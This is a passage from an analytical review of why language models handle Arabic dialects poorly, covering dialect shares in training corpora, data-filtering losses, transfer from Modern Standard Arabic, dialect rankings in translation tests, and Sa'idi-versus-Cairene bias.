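The gap in writing dialect remains after all these objections. Models often convey a sentence's meaning in Arabic but not in the requested dialect, and dialect speakers confirm this without any reference translation. The failure is severe in many smaller models and in some dialects, such as Mauritanian, but it nearly disappeared for GPT-4.1-mini and Jais-2-70B on simple Egyptian sentences. The gap in understanding dialect looks much smaller, although the evidence is mostly automatic scores for translations into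 English. The 16-point BLEU difference between GPT-5's two translation directions and the similar differences in other tables do not measure anything in particular. OpenAI and Google have since replaced all their models in these tests, and the size of the gap in the newest ones is unknown.

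## How much dialect the training data contains

Researchers usually blame the gap on training data, which contains much more MSA than dialect. Estimates of the imbalance vary widely. Dialect makes up about 20% of Arabic web pages by one count and about 5.6% of sentences by another. It makes up 0.1% of tokens in a corpus whose developers counted only the dialect they had deliberately added. These figures all describe open collections, because companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish their training data.

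### Where people write dialect

Arabs speak dialect far more than they write it, and much of their written dialect goes into private messages and social media. Developers take most of their pretraining text from web crawls such as Common Crawl, which programs collect by following links and saving the pages they find. These programs can't read private chats, and the people running them may leave out social media. In *ArabicWeb16*, Suwaileh, Kutlu and colleagues (2016) describe a crawl of 150 million Arabic pages from January 2016 that was meant to cover the dialects well. They searched Google and Bing for 1,104 dialect expressions and started some of their crawling from pages linked in Arabic tweets, but they excluded Twitter's own content.

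The dialect in web crawls often comes from comment sections. *Finding Moroccan Arabic (Darija) in Fineweb 2* (2024), by the developers of a language identifier called Gherbal, reports that a fair amount of the Darija found in Common Crawl data consisted of comments on general websites with no other connection to Morocco. One notice in MSA, which told readers that Facebook had hidden most of the comments and that the site was trying to restore them, appeared more than a thousand times.

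The rest came mostly from a few of the 4,003 domains where the team found Moroccan pages. Goud.ma supplied the most pages and 9esa.com the most words, but the team thought both were of limited use because they carry so much adult material. Only 40% of the sites had been active in 2022 or later. The text was also mostly prose. A small model that the team trained on it wrote like a storyteller, not like someone chatting, so even this material shows little about how Moroccans write to each other.

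### Five counts

The table gives the share of dialect in five collections of Arabic text.

| Collection | Share of dialect | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic pages of ClueWeb09 (2009) | 24% | pages | simple classifier |
| ArabicWeb16 (January 2016) | 21% | pages | same simple classifier |
| AraC4, a web corpus (2022 paper) | 5.7% | sentences | stronger classifier |
| Arabic tweets (2022 paper) | 28.4% | tweets | same stronger classifier |
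| Jais 2 pretraining text (2026) | 0.1% | tokens | developers' own selection |

Suwaileh and colleagues trained their classifier on about 7,000 tweets and comments for each of five varieties. It classified each page by its first 150 Arabic words, using "other" when it was less than 50% confident. They ran it on their own crawl and on an older one from 2009. *A Large and Diverse Arabic Corpus for Language Modeling* (2022) reprints the 2016 results in more detail, and the table rounds them to one decimal place.

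| Variety | 2009 crawl | 2016 crawl |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | 76% | 78.9% |
| Egyptian | 6% | 6.1% |
| Gulf | 10% | 5.0% |
| Levantine | 6% | 4.8% |
| Maghrebi | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Other | under 1% | 1.9% |

The share of MSA hardly changed in seven years, although Arabs took up social media in that time. The method could undercount dialect, because reading only the first 150 words would miss dialect comments under an MSA article. It could also overstate the amount of dialect in the text that developers use today, because forums made up more than half of the 100 largest domains in the crawl, which may therefore contain more conversation. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the classifier.

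*JASMINE* (Nagoudi, Abdul-Mageed and colleagues, 2022), which describes a family of Arabic language models, gives the other two classifier-based figures. The team used a classifier with an F1 of about 88 out of 100 to separate MSA from dialect in 100 million samples each from its web text and its tweets. The classifier found five times as much dialect in the tweets as in the web text, but still classed more than 70% of the tweets as MSA.

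A second classifier then guessed the country of the dialect text. It labelled 80% of the dialect in the web sample as Egyptian, 2.86% as Bahraini and 1.85% as Libyan. In ArabicWeb16, only 29% of the dialect pages were Egyptian. The true Egyptian share could be anywhere between the two figures, because the country classifier's F1 was only about 40. Its second-place ranking for Bahrain is also unlikely to be right, since the country has well under 1% of the world's Arabs. *NADI 2022* (2022), a report on a dialect-identification contest, found that even complex neural systems had difficulty naming the country from a short text.

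The training data for Jais 2 combines web text with small, hand-picked collections, including about 600 million tokens of dialect in 17 varieties, mainly Moroccan, Egyptian, Gulf, Iraqi and Emirati. This selected dialect makes up about 0.1% of the 624 billion tokens of Arabic text. That share leaves out any dialect scattered through the web text, and the amount can be substantial. In JASMINE's web text, the only source with a dialect label was a set of Egyptian pages with 3.8 million tokens, or 0.016% of the total. Yet the classifier marked 5.7% of the sentences in AraC4, by far the largest source, as dialect.

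If 5.7% of the web text in Jais 2 were also dialect, that would be about 35 billion tokens, nearly sixty times the selected amount. Even if nine in ten of those sentences were really MSA, the web text would still contain about six times as much dialect as was selected. The 0.1% is therefore a lower limit on the share of dialect in Jais 2, and the true share is probably much higher.

### What labels and filters lose

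Developers can lose dialect text before training, both when they run a program to identify the language of each page in the web crawl and when they discard pages that look like poor text.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built *FineWeb2*, an open corpus of five billion documents in over a thousand languages, from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They point out that when a language identifier has no label for a variety, pages in that variety are either lost or put under another label, so they chose GlotLID, which has separate labels for some of the dialects. Even when a rare variety has its own label, most of the pages given that label can be in other varieties. Suppose that 1% of a million Arabic pages are Moroccan, and that a program recognises 95% of those and mistakes 5% of the others for Moroccan. It will label 9,500 pages as Moroccan correctly and 49,500 wrongly, so 84% of its "Moroccan"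 pages will be something else. If only 0.1% of the pages are Moroccan, the figure is 98%. Penedo and colleagues warn that pages from a larger related language can make up more than 90% of a small language's data.

The Gherbal team ran its classifier on 5.8 million FineWeb2 pages, with 2.8 billion tokens, that GlotLID had labelled as Moroccan. Gherbal accepted 37,352 of them, or 0.64%, with 75 million tokens, and a manual check supported its choices. The team seems to have used the data from before quality filtering, so the finished subset was probably cleaner. Gherbal may also have been too strict, because it averaged its scores over all the sentences on a page, so an MSA article with Moroccan comments would tend to be rejected. The team estimates that Gherbal missed about 10% of the Moroccan text, but that estimate rests on an earlier edition of FLORES+, a multilingual test whose Moroccan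 sentences are reportedly close to MSA.

The team ran Gherbal on 24.2 million pages labelled MSA, and it flagged fewer than 100 as Moroccan, all of them wrongly. Of 600,000 pages of Arabic in Latin letters, it accepted 15,000. Excluding pages in Latin letters, at most one page in 800 of the Arabic it checked was mainly Moroccan. In ArabicWeb16, the figure for Maghrebi pages was one in thirty. Maghrebi is a broader category than Moroccan, but that doesn't explain much of the gap, because Gherbal tends to accept Algerian and Tunisian as Moroccan too. The older classifier used for ArabicWeb16 was trained on equal numbers of examples of each variety, and probably mistook a lot of MSA for dialect when it was applied to a web that is mostly MSA. If so, the real share of dialect on the web is well below a fifth. The same objection applies, with less force, to JASMINE's 5.7%.

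Penedo and colleagues responded to the problem by listing words that are common in one language and rare in others. About a third of their 1,900 languages had a contamination score above 10%. For those, they dropped every page that contained none of the listed words, unless its web address pointed to the language. Manual checks in three languages showed that this raised the share of correct pages by up to almost 30%. However, the filter can also remove real dialect pages, because a lightly dialectal page may contain no word that MSA lacks. Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* download page has a folder of discarded documents for Mesopotamian Arabic, the dialect of Iraq, so readers can check what was removed.

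Confidence thresholds can remove mixed text as well. Penedo and colleagues keep a page only if GlotLID's confidence in its label exceeds a cut-off, which they calculate for each language as

cut-off = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

from the scores of all pages with that label. For Arabic, they found that models did best with a cut-off above 0.8. A page that scores 0.6 for MSA and 0.35 for Egyptian would go into the MSA pile and then fall below the line. They chose their settings by training small models and testing them on 15 Arabic tasks, such as exam questions and reading comprehension. None of those tasks was designed to test dialect, so the experiment had no way to register a loss of dialect text.

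Other developers have similar rules. LightOn, a French AI company, kept text for an Arabic corpus only if a classifier gave it a score of at least 0.65 for Arabic or English. It then removed documents with an unsuitable number of words, a rule that could easily exclude short forum exchanges. The developers of Jais discarded any document with even a little noise when they built their first models, but for Jais 2 they discarded only documents that were mostly noise and cleaned the rest. Informal writing tends to be noisy, so this change probably saved some dialect, but they don't report how much.

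### How often a model sees a word

Suppose a word appears once in every million tokens of its variety of Arabic, and a phrase once in every hundred million. The table shows how often each would appear in different bodies of text.

| Text | Tokens | Word | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Arabic text in Jais 2 | 624 billion | 624,000 | 6,240 |
| Scattered dialect in Jais 2, if 5.7% | 35 billion | 35,000 | 350 |
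| Selected dialect in Jais 2 | 600 million | 600 | 6 |
| One of its 17 dialects, in equal shares | 35 million | 35 | 0.35 |
| Moroccan pages that Gherbal accepted | 75 million | 75 | 0.75 |

The dialects don't have equal shares. If the five main ones made up 80% of the selected text, the other twelve would have 10 million tokens each, and the word would appear ten times. If the phrase appears 0.35 times on average, the chance that it never appears is e^(−0.35), or about 70%. The true chance is higher because people repeat a phrase within a conversation, which clusters its appearances in a few documents.

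A model may well learn to recognise a dialect word from 35 examples, particularly if it resembles a word the model already knows, but learning to write it is harder. If an MSA synonym is as common in MSA as the dialect word is in its dialect, the synonym appears about 18,000 times as often in the training data. The model will predict the synonym unless the request and the surrounding words point clearly to the dialect.

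Developers can train a model on a small collection several times. After the main training of Jais 2, its developers ran another two passes over new material that included their specialised Arabic collections. Repetition raises the counts in the table, but it doesn't add phrases that the collection lacks.

Much more dialect text exists than this. The JASMINE team's sample of 1.5 billion tweets contained 21.9 billion tokens. If dialect tweets are as long as the others, about 6 billion of those tokens were dialect, ten times the text selected for Jais 2. The sample was about a ninth of the tweets the team had stored, but the team kept the tweets out of pretraining and used them only to fine-tune one model. For the larger dialects, then, the shortage depends partly on who has the text and whether they choose to use it.

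### Raw text and parallel text

Arabic dialects are short of both raw text, which is ordinary writing in a dialect, and parallel text, which pairs sentences with their translations. The two shortages should affect translation differently. The figures above concern raw text, and parallel text is far scarcer. MADAR contains around 650,000 words of dialect in total, whereas Briakou and colleagues found tens of millions of accidental sentence pairs in PaLM's training text.

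Even when web pages pair dialect with a translation, datasets built from them usually don't label the dialect. OPUS's *NLLB v1*, a public collection of sentence pairs mined from the web, has one code for Arabic and none for Egyptian, Moroccan, Tunisian or Levantine. Any dialect in it is mixed in with MSA, and a system trained on it gets no signal that the sentences belong to different varieties.

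A lack of raw text should hurt translation into dialect more than translation out of it. When a model reads a Tunisian sentence, it can often work out an unfamiliar word from the words around it, some of which also exist in MSA. To translate into Tunisian, it has to produce *barsha* for "very" without those clues, and rank it above MSA *jiddan*.

A lack of parallel text should hurt translation both into and out of a dialect, because each sentence pair can be used to learn either direction. It should hurt dedicated translation systems most, because they have little else to learn from. General-purpose models can partly compensate by learning from raw text, which may be why they beat NLLB in all nine dialects that El Mekki and colleagues compared.

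The measured gap is small from dialect into English and large in the other direction, which looks more like a shortage of raw dialect text than a shortage of translated sentence pairs. But a model trained on plenty of dialect would show the same pattern if it tended to answer in standard Arabic, so the pattern doesn't establish the cause. The two shortages are also hard to study separately, because languages with little raw text usually have few sentence pairs too, as in PaLM's training data.

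### What MSA teaches a model about the dialects

Few dialects have enough text of their own, but all of them share words, names and much of their grammar with MSA. A model trained on billions of words of MSA has therefore already learned part of every dialect, which researchers call transfer.

The JASMINE models were pretrained almost entirely on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and classical Arabic. Nagoudi and colleagues measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The largest model scored 30 on articles from the MSA Wikipedia and 87 on articles from the Egyptian Wikipedia, while the smallest scored 52 and 182. All the models were trained on the same text, so the larger one learned more from it, and it improved more on Egyptian than on MSA. The type of text also affects perplexity, so these scores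 give only a rough idea of the effect of having little dialect in the training data. A multilingual model called mGPT scored far better on the Egyptian articles (142) than on the MSA ones (394).

Khalak, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *From FusHa to Folk* (*fusha* is the Arabic name for the standard language), studied transfer more directly. They used encoders, models that turn a sentence into numbers but don't write text. Three general encoders were trained on MSA, a mixture of dialects, or both together with classical Arabic. The others were each trained on a single dialect. The researchers froze every model and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on its internal numbers to do three tasks: label each word's part of speech, find names, and decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. A classifier this simple can succeed only if the model already represents the information clearly.

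The MSA model transferred well to the dialects when tagging parts of speech and recognizing names, and sometimes did better than models trained on the dialect itself. Khalak and colleagues suggest this is because the varieties have similar syntax and people writing in dialect often keep names in their MSA form. The model was weaker on sentiment for most dialects, because sentiment depends on dialect idioms, spellings and forms of negation that were absent from its MSA training data.

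How well the models trained on a single dialect did depended on how much of it they had read.

| Dialect | Larger training text | Smaller training text |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi | 2.7 billion tokens | 45.4 million |
| Egyptian | 1.07 billion | 37.2 million |
| Moroccan | 100 million | |
| Algerian | 20 million | 1.9 million |
| Omani | | 3.8 million |
| Lebanese | | 3.6 million |
| Jordanian | | 2.6 million |

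Models trained on the larger Egyptian and Algerian texts often beat the general models on their own dialect, but the general models were better for Lebanese and Jordanian. The amount of text needed varied by dialect. The Algerian model did well with only 20 million tokens, but 37 million were apparently not enough for the Egyptian model to do so reliably. Standard Arabic helps less with Algerian because the two are further apart, so a small amount of Algerian text may have made more difference.

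The multi-dialect model was trained on 5.8 billion tokens, more than any single-dialect model, but the best single-dialect models still often beat it on their own dialects. Khalak and colleagues call this negative interference, meaning that what a model learns from one variety makes it worse at another. On MSA text, the model trained only on MSA beat both the mixed model and the multi-dialect one, so a developer who tests only on MSA has a reason to leave dialect out of the training data.

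The study has some weaknesses. The models differ in vocabulary and training settings as well as in data. No public set of Gulf sentences with marked names existed, so the team used a CAMeLBERT model to mark the names. The three general models tested are also from the CAMeLBERT family, which may have given them an advantage on that task.

The study also did not test translation, and transfer could work quite differently when a model has to write. Every word that a dialect shares with MSA helps the model understand the dialect. When the model writes in the dialect and lacks a word, however, it will use the MSA one, and the sentence will be grammatical and understandable but in the wrong variety. Knowledge of MSA would then mask the shortage of dialect data in translations into English, but the shortage would show in translations from English into the dialect.

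### Does the amount of text predict the gap?

Scarcity of text does not seem to fully explain why models do worse on some dialects. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen, 2023) measured translation and speech recognition on regional dialects of several languages, some with plenty of data and some with little, and compared the drops in performance with economic, social and linguistic factors. The amount of training data and how it was collected both had significant effects, but these differed between models and languages. The models tested are now several generations old.

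The newer evidence from Arabic is also mixed. Khalak and colleagues tested how well their single-dialect models handled MSA, and found that models generally did better if they had more training text or if their dialect was spoken closer to Yemen. MSA has no homeland, so they used Yemen as a stand-in because several studies place the dialects of that area near classical or standard Arabic. But the effects of distance and data are hard to separate. The Saudi model had the most text and Saudi Arabia borders Yemen, while the Moroccan and Algerian models had much less text and their countries are thousands of kilometres away. Oman is an exception, since it also borders Yemen but its model had little text. Muscat's dialect shares more vocabulary with MSA than any other in MADAR, yet the Omani model, with 3.8 million tokens, did worse on MSA than the Egyptian model from the same family, with 37.2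 million. In that case the amount of text seems to have mattered more than closeness.

Adding text from other varieties helps some dialects and harms others. The general models did better than a dialect's own model when that dialect had little data, but usually did worse for Egyptian and Saudi, which had the most. Khalak and colleagues note that earlier studies had found the same trade-off between languages. The total amount of Arabic in a model's training data is therefore a poor guide to how well it will handle a particular dialect.

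Egyptian also doesn't fit a simple rule that translation improves in proportion to the amount of text. ArabicWeb16 had about 13 times as many MSA pages as Egyptian ones. Yet Jon and colleagues found almost no errors when they checked GPT-4.1-mini's Egyptian travel phrases by hand, while EuroLLM-9B, a much weaker model, often slipped into MSA. There may already be enough Egyptian text that more would add little, at least for easy sentences. That would explain GPT-4.1-mini's success but not EuroLLM's failure, unless EuroLLM's developers used far less of the available Egyptian text. Neither model's developer has published how much dialect its training data contains, so outsiders can't check.

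## Why some dialects are translated better than others

Models are much better at some dialects than at others. When GPT-4.1-mini translated from English, it scored highest on Egyptian and Syrian and lowest on Algerian and Tunisian. Researchers usually attribute this ranking to how much has been published in each dialect. The main rival explanation is distance from MSA, since a model that handles MSA well should do better on dialects that resemble it. The two explanations are hard to separate because the lowest-scoring dialects are far from MSA and also have little published text. The most useful dialects for separating them are Omani, which is close to MSA but rarely written, and Moroccan, which is distant but better published.

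### Speakers and published text

Cairo has been the centre of Arab cinema since the 1930s, and Egyptian films, television serials and songs have made its dialect familiar across the region. Syrian serials and Lebanese pop songs have done the same for Levantine Arabic on a smaller scale. This popularity gives models more text to train on, because people write down lyrics and transcripts and post quotations on fan forums. Few Yemeni or Libyan productions have a large enough audience to generate such text. Wikipedia has editions in only two Arabic dialects, Egyptian and Moroccan, and automated tools produced much of the Egyptian one.

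Social media probably matter more, because ordinary people write dialect there in bulk. But the amount of text doesn't follow the number of speakers. Among the single-dialect models that Khalak and colleagues compared, the largest Saudi one was trained on over a hundred times as much text as the largest Algerian one, although Algeria has more inhabitants. Part of the difference may come from how hard each team searched for text, and many Algerians write online in French or in Arabic spelled with Latin letters.

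Public datasets also favour some dialects. Among the main parallel collections that El Mekki and colleagues list, PADIC, from 2015, has about 6,400 sentences for each of its Maghrebi and Levantine varieties. The newer WMT24++ covers only two Arabic dialects, Egyptian and Saudi. MADAR has six times as many sentences for Cairo or Beirut as for Sana'a or Tripoli. None of these covers Mauritanian. But Tunisian is in PADIC and is one of MADAR's five larger sets, and GPT-4.1-mini still scored lowest on it, so a few thousand translated sentences apparently don't improve translation much.

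Across languages in general, the amount of published text predicts translation quality well. Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT MT*, had ChatGPT translate from English into 203 languages and compared it with NLLB, a dedicated translation system. The best predictor by far of how the two systems compared was the number of Wikipedia pages in the language, with a correlation of 0.68. The study used the page count as a stand-in for how much text exists and did not include the number of speakers, so it does not show whether text predicts quality better than speakers do. The pattern fits Arabic dialects poorly. Iraqi Arabic has no Wikipedia of its own, yet it was among the five languages where ChatGPT beat NLLB by the most (44.7 chrF against 31.9). One possible reason is that some of the dialect sentences in the test, FLORES+, lean towards MSA.

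### The ranking in 2023 and since

*TARJAMAT* (Kadaoui, Magdy and colleagues, 2023) provided an early ranking of Arabic dialects. It tested how well ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's Bard translated ten varieties of Arabic into English, with 200 sentences for each. For the eight dialects, native speakers transcribed and translated sentences from television series for the project, so no model could have seen the translations in training. The MSA sentences came from news websites, and the sentences in Classical Arabic, the language of the Quran, came from books of the first two Islamic centuries.

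The results in the table come from prompts without worked examples. COMET, the learned metric, is more useful here than for translation into Arabic, because the output is English and can't be in the wrong dialect.

| Variety | GPT-4, BLEU | GPT-4, COMET | Google Translate, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 43.2 | 86.3 | 66.0 |
| Moroccan | 32.9 | 73.9 | 16.9 |
| Palestinian | 32.0 | 76.6 | 25.8 |
| Jordanian | 24.6 | 76.4 | 29.4 |
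| Emirati | 23.9 | 72.9 | 19.6 |
| Egyptian | 21.2 | 74.1 | 18.1 |
| Algerian | 18.4 | 65.1 | 11.9 |
| Yemeni | 14.3 | 62.5 | 13.3 |
| Classical Arabic | 11.8 | 71.5 | 14.3 |
| Mauritanian | 9.2 | 59.2 | 7.7 |

Both of GPT-4's scores are lowest for the Mauritanian, Yemeni and Algerian dialects. Kadaoui and colleagues concluded that the models struggled most with dialects that had few public datasets. They saw a similar pattern in Bard's outright failures, such as refusing to translate or answering in MSA when the prompt asked for English. They advised caution about this link because the companies behind the models disclose little about their training data.

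The ranking is rough because each dialect's sentences came from different programmes, and some may be harder to translate. BLEU can also be misleading. It put Classical Arabic below seven of the eight dialects, even though people have been publishing in it for some 1,400 years, while COMET put it in the middle. The Moroccan result is more informative. GPT-4 scored nearly twice as high as Google Translate on Moroccan, but lower on Jordanian. A general-purpose model would have that advantage on Moroccan if the dialect had a fair amount of ordinary text online and much less translated text.

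Mauritanian was still the weakest dialect three years later in the AlexandriaX competition, but the rest of the ranking is different in newer tests. In GPT-4.1-mini's scores, Yemeni is in the middle, above Lebanese, and Moroccan is third from last. These scores are for translation into the dialects, whereas the 2023 test covered translation out of them, so models may understand Moroccan fairly well but write it badly.

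### Cairo and southern Egypt

The bias towards published varieties also exists within a single country. Egyptian is the best-served dialect in language technology, but "Egyptian" there usually means the speech of educated people in Cairo. Sa'idi, the dialect of southern Egypt, is the country's second most spoken. Many Egyptians stereotype it as rural and uneducated, and it rarely appears in online collections. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, September 2026) reports two experiments that compared how language models handle Sa'idi and Cairene.

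The first measured to which dialect a model assigns higher probability. Eida and colleagues took sentences from a corpus of Sa'idi literature and changed a Sa'idi feature in each to its Cairene equivalent. They also made a third version, with a meaningless form of similar length in place of the feature, to check whether a model could distinguish Sa'idi from gibberish. Of the 134 sets, 41 differed in pronunciation as shown in the writing, 27 in word structure, 21 in spelling and 20 in a whole word. The rest apparently combined several changes. The table shows some of the differences between the dialects.

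| Meaning | MSA | Cairene | Sa'idi |
|---|---|---|---|
| how | كيف | ازاي | كيف |
| where | أين | فين | وين |
| now | الآن | دلوقتي | دلوقت |
| I | أنا | أنا | أني |
| here | هنا | هنا | اهنه |
| will (prefix) | سـ | هـ | عـ |

Neither Sa'idi nor Cairene Arabic is consistently closer to MSA. Sa'idi has the same written word as MSA for "how", while Cairene has the same words as MSA for "I" and "here".

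Each version's score was the sum of the log-probabilities that a model gave to its tokens, divided by the sentence's length so that longer sentences weren't at a disadvantage. Jasmine-350M, two generations of Jais, and Nile-Chat-4B, which had extra pretraining on Egyptian text, ranked the Cairene version first about 80% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a multilingual model, did so about half the time. The meaningless version came first in about 2% of cases, or 11% for Llama. When the Cairene version won, the Sa'idi one still beat the meaningless one about 90% of the time. The models had therefore learned that the Sa'idi forms exist but gave them lower probability, even though the rest of each sentence was Sa'idi.

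The amount of training text explains this result well. Llama, which presumably had the least Egyptian text, showed the weakest preference. Nile-Chat-4B had the most and was the only model to rank Egyptian above MSA, but it favoured Cairene as strongly as the others did. More text labelled Egyptian therefore helps little with Sa'idi if most of it comes from Cairo.

In a preliminary check for the same paper, Eida and colleagues compared MADAR's translations for three Egyptian cities with the MSA versions. The models preferred the MSA sentences most often, followed by those from Aswan, in the far south, then Alexandria, then Cairo. The Aswan translators may have kept more MSA words. The bias against southern speech that appeared when a single feature changed therefore did not appear when southern speakers wrote whole sentences.

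The second experiment tested whether the bias affects performance. Eida and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice exam questions, changing one or more of 24 grammatical features, such as negation, pronouns and question words. They took the questions from ArabicMMLU, which is in MSA, an Egyptian version of it in *ARADICE* (Mousi, Durrani and colleagues, 2024), and the Egyptian part of Altakrori and colleagues' DialectalArabicMMLU. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost compared with the Cairene version.

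| Questions | Model | One Sa'idi feature | Two or more Sa'idi features | Two or more meaningless forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | Jais-2-8B | 1.1 | 3.3 | 8.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| | Nile-Chat-4B | 0.6 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| AraDiCE, Egyptian | Jais-2-8B | 1.4 | 3.9 | 8.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| | Nile-Chat-4B | 0.5 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| DialectalArabicMMLU, Egyptian | Jais-2-8B | gain of 0.1 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
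| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| | Nile-Chat-4B | 1.7 | 2.7 | 6.8 |

The losses are small but nearly always in the same direction. Eida and colleagues checked them with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that a model gets right in one version and wrong in the other, and measures whether the split is more uneven than expected by chance. Jais-2-8B showed a significant bias on almost every set, though on DialectalArabicMMLU only with three or more Sa'idi features. The other two models' results were significant in a few conditions, and some of those effects disappeared when the questions contained more Sa'idi features.

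Of the questions that Nile-Chat-4B answered correctly in Cairene in the study, it got 30% to 35% wrong when a single feature changed to Sa'idi. Of those it answered correctly in Sa'idi, it got 28% to 32% wrong in Cairene. Most of the loss therefore comes from the model's instability, since small changes in wording alter its answers in either direction.

The second experiment is also a weak test of Sa'idi as people speak it. Short spellings of "in" and "on" and a short form of "which" account for 81% of the altered cases, and Cairenes probably also use the first two in casual messages. The researchers left out vocabulary and spelling differences, which are harder to substitute automatically, so a question in full Sa'idi might cause larger losses. They tested only small open models, and neither experiment involved translation. The first experiment is more relevant to translation, because a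 model that writes Egyptian picks its words by the same probabilities.

Eida and colleagues describe a cycle behind the shortage of dialect text. Speakers of a stigmatised dialect may avoid writing it online even when they have internet access, so developers have less text to train on. The resulting tools work less well in that dialect, which gives its speakers another reason to avoid it. The experiments support the claim that less training text leads to worse tools, but they did not measure how people choose what to write.

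### Distance from standard Arabic

Mousi and colleagues gave four open models several possible replies to a message and asked them to pick the one in the right dialect. The models did best on Gulf Arabic, which the researchers attributed to its closeness to MSA. But when the models translated dialect into English, three of the four scored highest on Egyptian. Jais, for example, reached 40.2 BLEU on Egyptian and 36.1 on both Gulf and Levantine. These scores are easier to compare across dialects than most, because the test data, MADAR, has the same phrases in every dialect and the English references are largely the same. For translation from English into dialect, every score was below 4 BLEU, which is too low to rank the dialects.

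The results on the exam questions in DialectalArabicMMLU fit the distance explanation better. Altakrori and colleagues tested 19 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on the same questions in each variety. They also asked the models to identify the variety, which a random guess would get right 17% of the time.

| Variety | Word similarity to MSA | Average accuracy on questions | Correctly identified |
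|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 1 | 51.9% | 60.2% |
| Emirati | 0.61 | 49.8% | 5.8% |
| Egyptian | 0.59 | 48.9% | 37.3% |
| Saudi | 0.70 | 48.2% | 8.2% |
| Syrian | 0.51 | 46.6% | 15.4% |
| Moroccan | 0.41 | 45.0% | 25.2% |

Across the five dialects, accuracy correlates with similarity to MSA at 0.80, although five data points are very few. The models were most accurate on Emirati, even though they rarely recognised it as Emirati and far more people publish in Egyptian. They could evidently answer the questions without knowing the dialect itself, because so much of the wording was close to MSA.

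Moroccan had the lowest score of the five dialects for 16 of the 19 models, but even here distance from MSA can't be the whole explanation. Two of the exceptions, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B, scored so poorly on all five dialects that the order means little. The third was NileChat-3B (unrelated to Nile-Chat-4B), which its developers adapted to Egyptian and Moroccan text. It scored 52.8% on Moroccan and 55.6% on MSA, a gap of 2.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the average model. Training on text in a distant dialect seems to make up for much of the distance, at least in understanding.

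Jon and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1-mini to write either in "Arabic" or in a named dialect, and comparing the results can roughly separate the two explanations for writing. If the model answered the "Arabic" prompt mostly in MSA, the score of that output against a dialect's references roughly measures how close the dialect is to MSA. The improvement from naming the dialect then roughly measures how much the model knows of it beyond MSA.

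| Dialect | chrF when the prompt asked for "Arabic" | Change when it named the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Omani | 50.7 | −3.8 |
| Saudi | 40.3 | +7.0 |
| Yemeni | 37.4 | +8.9 |
| Syrian | 34.3 | +16.8 |
| Libyan | 33.3 | +9.8 |
| Palestinian | 33.1 | +17.4 |
| Algerian | 32.8 | +7.3 |
| Egyptian | 32.5 | +19.7 |
| Moroccan | 27.7 | +13.5 |
| Tunisian | 25.3 | +10.8 |

Libyan, Palestinian, Algerian and Egyptian score within a point of one another when the prompt says only "Arabic", so by this measure they are about equally far from MSA. But naming the dialect in the prompt adds more than 17 points for Egyptian and Palestinian and fewer than 10 for Libyan and Algerian. Distance from MSA can't explain that difference, and neither can the number of speakers, since Algeria has about eight times the population of the Palestinian territories. Across all fifteen dialects, the scores from the two prompts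 have a correlation of only 0.43.

Palestinian probably benefits from being very similar to Jordanian and close to Syrian and Lebanese, because a model can learn much of it from text in those dialects. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) found some support for this kind of sharing. It compared how models represent MADAR sentences internally, and the overlap was strongest between nearby cities such as Rabat and Fes, or Tunis and Sfax. Closeness to a dialect with a lot of published text may therefore help as much as closeness to MSA.

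Omani and Moroccan show the separate effects of similarity to MSA and the amount of published text. An answer in MSA matches the Omani references better than those of any other dialect, and naming Omani makes the score worse. The model seems to know almost nothing specific to Omani, and the dialect's respectable score comes from its similarity to MSA. Moroccan has one of the lowest starting scores and gains 13.5 points, nearly twice as much as neighbouring Algerian, but still ends up near the bottom. The model seems to have learned a good deal of Moroccan from the larger amount of published text, but not enough to make up for its distance from MSA when writing the dialect.

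These comparisons have weaknesses. A dialect that starts close to MSA has less room to improve, which may be why Saudi gains little despite its large presence on social media. Algerian references may contain French words and unpredictable spellings, which would lower the overlap even for a good translation. Some of the answers to the plain request may have been in dialect.

Yemeni fits the distance explanation poorly. Khalak and colleagues used Yemen as a proxy for the home of MSA, yet in 2023 GPT-4 was worse at understanding Yemeni than any other dialect except Mauritanian. Neither distance nor the amount of training text neatly explains their own measurements. They compared the internal representations of each single-dialect model with those of a model trained on MSA, and found that the Saudi model was the most similar, followed by the Algerian, Egyptian and Moroccan ones. If distance decided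 the order, Algerian would not come before Egyptian, and if the amount of text did, a model trained on 20 million tokens would not come before one trained on a billion. They suggest repeating the comparison with equal amounts of text and identical settings, which would separate the effects of distance and data more clearly than any ranking of finished models.

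## Unstandardised spelling and the splitting of words into tokens

Unstandardised spelling and the splitting of words into tokens could both make dialects harder to translate, but tests on Arabic have so far found only small effects. If people spell a dialect word in several ways, a model sees fewer examples of each spelling, so a dialect with little training data effectively has even less than its word count suggests. Dialects also build words differently from MSA, and the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, takes most of its Arabic vocabulary from common MSA words. Even so, tokenisers do not split dialect words much more than MSA ones.

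### How dialects build and spell words

Arabic joins many small words to the verb or noun next to them. A single MSA word can mean "and they will recognise it", an example that *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) uses. The dialects do the same with small words of their own. Egyptian negation wraps around the verb, so "he does not say it" is the single word *mabi'ulhash*:

| Sound | *ma* | *b* | *i* | *'ul* | *ha* | *sh* |
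|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual spelling | م or ما | ب | ي | قول | ها | ش |
| Meaning | not | habitual or current action | he | say | it | not |

MSA uses two words for this, لا يقولها, with nothing after the pronoun.

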